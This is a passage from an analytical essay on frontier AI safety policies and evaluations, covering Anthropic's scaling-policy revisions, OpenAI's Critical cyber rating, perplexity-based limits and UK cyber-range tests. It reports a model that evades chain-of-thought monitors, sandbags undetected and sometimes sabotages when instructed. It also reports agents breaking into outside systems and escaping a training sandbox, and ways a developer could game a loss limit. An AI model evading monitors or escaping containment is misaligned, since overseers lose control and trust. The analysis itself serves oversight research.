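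The ASL-3 safeguards are the policy's best result. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its models were safe, because they had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could not show that they were dangerous either, and slower studies did not settle the matter, so it decided to act as though they had reached the threshold. To comply, its engineers built increasingly accurate *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

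The claim about incentives is modest and plausible, but Anthropic had trouble keeping the safeguards working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a later company document of the same name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's central promise stayed in the policy through every revision until 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer made that commitment unconditionally.

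Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, so a model that approached one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could currently meet its SL5 security standard, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and that meeting it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

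It chose to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, the two lists look roughly like this:

| When models can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
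| Replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, but covering well-funded groups |
| Commit serious sabotage from a trusted position | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue goals for security, record-keeping and testing | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models' own goals |

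The thresholds remain, but for the more advanced abilities, reaching one no longer stops the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, explains that at the automated-research threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap is a public list of goals, such as keeping central records of all important development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for those projects.

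In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a comparable case itself. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Since both require good evidence, Anthropic will usually be able to continue when it is in doubt.

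Version 3.0 reduced what Anthropic had to do about risks, but it strengthened monitoring by requiring more public disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses its models and safeguards together and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge where its practice falls short of what it recommends to the industry.

### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

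Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. They argued that the old promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive, and that the company had withdrawn it before reaching the levels where stopping would have cost the most. They also objected that employees, customers and officials who had relied on the promise had no say in its withdrawal.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the policy had always been a "living document", with a published procedure for changing it, and that keeping the promise might do harm. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One company's pause might not lower the total risk from all developers, which is what matters to the public.

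Anthropic followed its procedure, but it also withdrew something it had described as a commitment for more than two years. It is harder to say whether it had learned something that justified the withdrawal. It had seen that the thresholds were ambiguous, but in the biological case it had dealt with ambiguity by taking precautions, which is an argument for keeping a strict rule. It had also observed that governments were slow. The case for dropping the pause depends mainly on the competitive danger, which was a forecast. The company wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

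Revising a rule because of a forecast is sometimes sensible, particularly when waiting for proof would be disastrous. An adaptive manager, though, would treat the forecast as one of several hypotheses and write down what evidence would count against it. A rival hypothesis is that a leading company's pause would push competitors and governments to take the danger more seriously. Anthropic held a version of this view in 2023, and it gave up its commitment to an unconditional pause without having tried one.

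Anthropic deserves some credit for candour because it listed what it had expected the policy to do and reported which expectations had failed. Few of the land and river agencies ever did this. Anthropic also changed the assumptions behind the policy along with the rules, which is double-loop learning. But the company had more to gain from some conclusions than from others, and the one it reached removed its most expensive obligation.

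### Defining automated research

The threshold that has changed most often concerns AI that does AI research. If models can speed up the development of better models, which then speed it up further, every other danger in the policy could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. Anthropic has had trouble stating when this has begun:

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models can significantly advance AI development |
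| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels: models can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as gains in models' overall abilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress is double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

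Under version 3.4, models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

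AI research assistants mainly improve the methods, since buying more chips depends on money and factories. If computing power still triples in a year, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient for effective compute to grow 81-fold. That is three years' normal improvement (3³ = 27). If AI only doubled the speed at which methods improved, they would become nine times as efficient, and effective compute would grow 27-fold. That is one and a half times the normal rate of progress and would not cross the threshold.

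In April, Anthropic revised the definition to specify overall progress, after readers noticed that the February wording could also refer to researchers' productivity. Anthropic said on its website that neither of the April changes significantly altered the policy's substance. In the changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the definition match what it had meant.

In July Anthropic considered a subtler case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress but an outside observer sees no change. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, so that two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9) take only one. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend might well continue, whereas the threshold was supposed to detect the start of a runaway process. It added that the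 threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Each revision made the definition clearer, and each time Anthropic chose the interpretation that was harder to meet. The July argument is good if a runaway is all that matters. It is weaker if the aim is also to know how much the company depends on AI to build AI, because in the imagined case AI would be doing much of the research and the definition would not capture it. Anthropic made these changes because of logical problems that came up in discussion, while its models were getting closer to the threshold, and it did not point to data showing that either earlier definition was wrong.

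### Measuring it

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for models of this kind. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy. The list of thresholds in version 3.4 does not include the one for entry-level research.

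The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of the autonomy tests. The employees used Claude every day and were well placed to judge it, but they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer, and 16 opinions provide little basis for comparison with the next model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated review, so outside scrutiny did affect the document.

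The second Risk Report, in August, kept the rating for risk from automated research at "low". According to the blogger's account, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating, again because the models had outgrown the best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a news summary, reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's software. Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI.

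In November METR published a higher figure for a slightly different measure. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). They believed AI's own help explained much of the increase.

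This is close to the threshold's wording, which requires doubled progress that is plausibly due to AI, but it isn't quite the same measurement. AI learns well-specified tasks most easily, so progress on them may overstate progress overall. The comparison with the previous year could err in either direction. AI was already helping by then, so a doubling since that time might be more than a doubling of the rate without AI. But the previous year might also have been slower than the fastest sustained period on record, which is the standard in version 3.4. The same estimate could therefore be used to argue that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it had not.

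Crossing the threshold would have limited consequences. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would have to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report from which it had removed important information. It would continue to pursue its Roadmap goals and would have to delay only in the two situations described in the appendix.

### Who approved the changes

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose revisions. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic adopted this wording in the 2024 rewrite and kept it in version 3.4. The company discloses each revision to the public no later than the day it takes effect, without a comment period.

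Anthropic uses the same procedure for every change to its policy, so removing a safeguard requires no more agreement than adding one. The duck managers, by contrast, find it harder to relax a rule than to tighten it.

For ordinary Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should go ahead, then inform the board and the Trust. But if Anthropic's case for proceeding rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This stricter rule is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive.

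Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but does not judge whether the company's decisions were good.

Until July, all employees with regular clearance could read Anthropic's complete Risk Reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive the full version, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. These reasons explain the change well enough, but it reduces the number of people who could notice that a report had left something out.

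### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for laws to slow the development of frontier AI and described several steps the company had taken itself. Press reports that day tended to combine these steps. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release, but the passages that Johnson and others quoted from the essay describe three separate decisions.

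The six-week delay applied to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had moved this stage from November to January for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the explanation. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and weight security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

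Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for models that capable. It had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, cited a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

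Version 3.4 does not appear to have required the training delay. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had clear evidence of a safe lead. He also did not justify the delay by saying that every competitor had shown its models to be safe. Anthropic instead used its freedom to pause in other circumstances, which it had clarified in the policy in April.

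The pause in releases is closer to a working trigger. Anthropic checked a safeguard, found it below the standard that more capable models needed, and held back the launch until the safeguard improved. This is how the 2023 design was supposed to work. Version 3.4 requires classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones, but Amodei described a higher standard, which the company chose for itself.

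Competition did not prevent the delay, although Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise partly for fear of falling behind. But a six-week delay is only a small test of that fear. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute rises by about 29 per cent in six weeks, and at 81-fold growth by about 66 per cent. A rival could gain an advantage in that time, but probably not a decisive one. Investors were not alarmed either. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed almost 16 per cent higher that day, though one day's price is weak evidence of what a year-long pause would cost.

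The company had other reasons to act. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described growing criticism from formerly allied safety researchers. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei also wanted competitors and legislators to follow the company's example. But public relations alone would not explain why it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

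In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go nearly far enough. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

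Until February, Anthropic had promised that if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next model, it would wait until it had them. In November it paused training for much the same reason, but voluntarily, and it can restart in January if it is satisfied with its own progress.

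## OpenAI's and Google's capability thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Like Anthropic, they write, interpret and revise their own policies. OpenAI had to apply its strictest rules in 2026, when one of its models reached the top level for the first time.

### How the two frameworks work

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI simplified it to two levels. A *High* model could make an existing route to severe harm easier to follow, and a *Critical* one could open a route that did not exist before. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could enable severe harm unless the company adds protections. The main rules are:

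| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case, which is a documented argument that the model is safe enough |
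| During development | The same standard for Critical models, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what it requires | Early-warning tests, and some protections before a model reaches a level |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

*Misalignment* means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules and investigations. OpenAI also keeps a list of possible dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for thresholds, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform on tests.

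Google has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The latest, 3.1, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and combined automated research and misalignment into one category. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement but says that the new section on governance is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google published this version without a press release but added a note about it to the previous version's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

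### Lowering requirements when a competitor does

Fortune (2025) reported that before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The revision allowed OpenAI to release models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. It also allowed OpenAI to reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

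OpenAI attached four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Relaxing safeguards when a competitor releases a model without them can be a reasonable response to evidence. Suppose 100 people want an OpenAI model's help with cyberattacks, and 90 of them can get equally good help from the competitor's model. OpenAI's safeguards now stop ten people instead of 100, while legitimate users still face the same delays and refusals. A regulator weighing the safeguards' benefit against the burden on legitimate users might relax them too.

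But the calculation depends on the competitor's model staying available and being just as useful. A court might order its withdrawal, or the company might fix its safeguards. Small increases in risk can also add up. If five developers in turn each make an adjustment that raises the total risk by 3 per cent, thinking that too small to matter, the risk ends up about 16 per cent higher (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16). The fourth condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still lets it use the least careful one as its standard for comparison.

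The clause also lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a competitor is careless, without requiring it to raise them when a competitor's safeguards improve. If the aim were simply to follow the evidence about risk, one would expect adjustments in both directions. A competitor's carelessness also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to lower its requirements, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions for doing so. Outsiders could tell whether it was acting on evidence about risk or for commercial reasons only if it published its estimates of the risk before and after the change.

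Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, and Google says its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI did not cite a competitor when it released its first Critical model.

### What followed the Critical rating

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, was Critical under OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems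 without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under the new requirements |
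| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had done with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, one of its safeguards, uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also set a trigger for stopping work that may be more precise than many used in land management. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

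The rule for releasing the model is much vaguer, because the framework does not say how much risk remains when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and restricted access to the most advanced functions. Still, OpenAI decided which safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model when it already had such a model waiting for release.

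One of those defences had become less reliable. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra controlled this text better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI said that this happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break security rules. The company deserves credit for publishing the finding, but no threshold required it to wait until monitoring improved.

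The Hugging Face break-in, more than the rating, prompted the two-week pause. Astra had no part in the break-in, and no earlier model had a Critical rating, so the damage came from a model below the top threshold. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as Sol. (*Reinforcement learning* is a later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.) OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework, which it promised to revise. It changed its rules in response to an unexpected event, as adaptive management intends, although the event was not a planned experiment.

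OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating.

### A common limit based on prediction

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that all the leading laboratories accept limits on how far *superintelligence*, AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

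Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

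Their suggested yardstick was *perplexity*, which the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average *loss* over *N* tokens is

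loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argued that a model's abilities come mostly from this training in prediction, so tracking it is essential to understanding AI progress. Perplexity also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that many tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, whereas pretraining loss has continued to measure progress. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain values until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

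### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

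| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that a low loss indicates a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

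These developers were not trying to get round a limit, but a binding limit would give them a reason to. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan thought a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, which makes perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

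A developer could use a subtler trick and have the model reserve 3 per cent of its probability for a token that never appears. The loss would rise by about 0.03, and the developer could undo the change later. Auditors might catch this by examining the training methods and data, but some legitimate changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens, also affect the loss. Larsen and his co-authors admit it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

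Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If the same applied to the leading companies' models, a limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was not sure that it would, especially once companies had to focus entirely on other methods.

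Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw the omission in OpenAI's own graph, where loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He still thought the measure useful, as did Larsen and his co-authors, who supported a limit if a reasonable third party administered it. Their larger worry was that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so progress could jump if the limit were relaxed or one company broke it.

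A useful indicator has to track the danger people are worried about, and perplexity tracks only part of it. The mule deer count at Pinedale had the same fault, because deer near the gas wells could die without much changing the combined herd's total. The people subject to a limit should also find it hard to change the indicator without changing the danger.

Perplexity could still serve as one of several triggers. Among the four OpenAI models above, a rule requiring a safety review for either a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3. Kaplan similarly proposed combining a measure of ability after training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors to work within the companies and check the figures. Combining measures would be harder to cheat than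 a single limit, but the companies would still have to agree on the values.

Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and it released the model the same day. Before the next release, the companies would need to decide how much worse monitoring could get before they had to stop.

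## Measuring frontier AI with evaluations and outside reviewers

A limit on how far monitoring may decline, or on anything else about a model, is only as good as the measurement behind it. For AI, evaluations replace bird counts and river thermometers but must meet the same requirements. A test has to measure the ability or tendency that the rule covers, with an error that people can estimate. Its results have to arrive before the decision, preferably from someone with no stake in them. The duck survey, which has counted birds in much the same way since 1955, meets these requirements fairly well. AI evaluations have trouble with all of them, and some of the most demanding tests stop being useful within months.

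### Networks built for models to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the government's science department, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its early ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They were built with a weak path for models to find, and the institute acknowledges that they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

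One evaluation, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, the AI Security Institute reported, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

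The Institute spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. As the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, nobody planted a way in, so a model had to find one that the designers had missed. On 1 December the Institute published the results for three OpenAI models:

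| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its ranges before.

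The models ran without their safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results show what the models can do, which is what a capability threshold concerns, but little about what the public could get them to do. A real network with the same design would probably have been harder to take over, because the test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The Institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, though the match with OpenAI's definition is imperfect. The first part of the definition concerns many real systems, whereas Zero Energy is one simulated network. The second part, which concerns a new kind of attack on a hardened target, is closer to what happened.

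With so few runs, chance can affect the results. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would win all twelve runs only about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78 per cent. Middling scores leave a wider range of plausible rates. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, so luck could account for the whole improvement.

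### How long a test stays useful

The November tests on Zero Energy came seven months after the first success on The Last Ones. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Zero Energy was also scored only as pass or fail, so it gave no warning that models were getting close. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and its successors always did. Counting steps on The Last Ones gave more warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

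The Institute's forecasts show why it is hard to set a test at the right difficulty. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since outpaced that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

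If designers need five months to build a test and want it to stay hard for a year afterwards, they have to allow for 17 months of progress. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every eight months, the test would need tasks about 4.4 times as long as models can manage when the work begins. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the tasks would need to be about 12 times as long. A test designed on the slower forecast would stay hard for only about five months after completion if the faster one was right.

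A test that models have already beaten can still confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and time and cost can still distinguish models after the success rate has reached 100 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, at less than half the cost.

Tests with several grades of difficulty should last longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that uses real software and hardware, from a company that tests AI models for security risks:

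| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The top difficulty grade leaves room to measure future models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Some of this may be chance, but the people who graded the challenges may also have misjudged which ones models would find difficult. If so, a score of zero on the top grade is weak evidence that a model is far from passing it.

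A rule that names a particular test will therefore go out of date quickly, and a rule that lets the developer pick a new test each time gives the developer control of the indicator. Testers can connect a new test's scale to the old one by running an old model on the new test, as the Institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only while the developer keeps the old model available. Wildlife managers do not have this option, because they cannot use a new survey method to count last decade's ducks.

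### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so those tests were no longer very informative. The company therefore supported an extensive *wet-lab trial*, which involves real laboratory work instead of written questions. The results were ambiguous, partly because, as Anthropic explained, such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

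Suppose a trial lasts six months and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example. When the results come in, the newest model will have about three times the effective compute of the one tested (√9 = 3). Salmon managers wait years for results, but they are still managing the same species when those results arrive.

Results from a slow trial can still show that safeguards are needed, even if they arrive after a newer model has been developed. If the old model gave people a lot of help with dangerous work, the new one probably would too. If it gave little help, the developer has learned much less about the new model, so a slow trial can set off a trigger but can seldom clear a model for release. Slow trials might be more valuable as a check on faster tests. Researchers could find out which quick test scores correlate with real help in the laboratory and rely on those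 for later models, but they would first need quick tests hard enough that more than a few models fail them.

Even when a test is fast, its results can reach the public too late. The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's launch, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. Its results for GPT-6 Astra appeared almost three months after that model's release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

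### Best performance and reliable performance

A precise, timely test can still measure the wrong thing. A model that scores well on single tries, for instance, may be unreliable over a series of tasks. If it has a 95 per cent chance of completing each task correctly and its errors are independent, it will complete ten in a row only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

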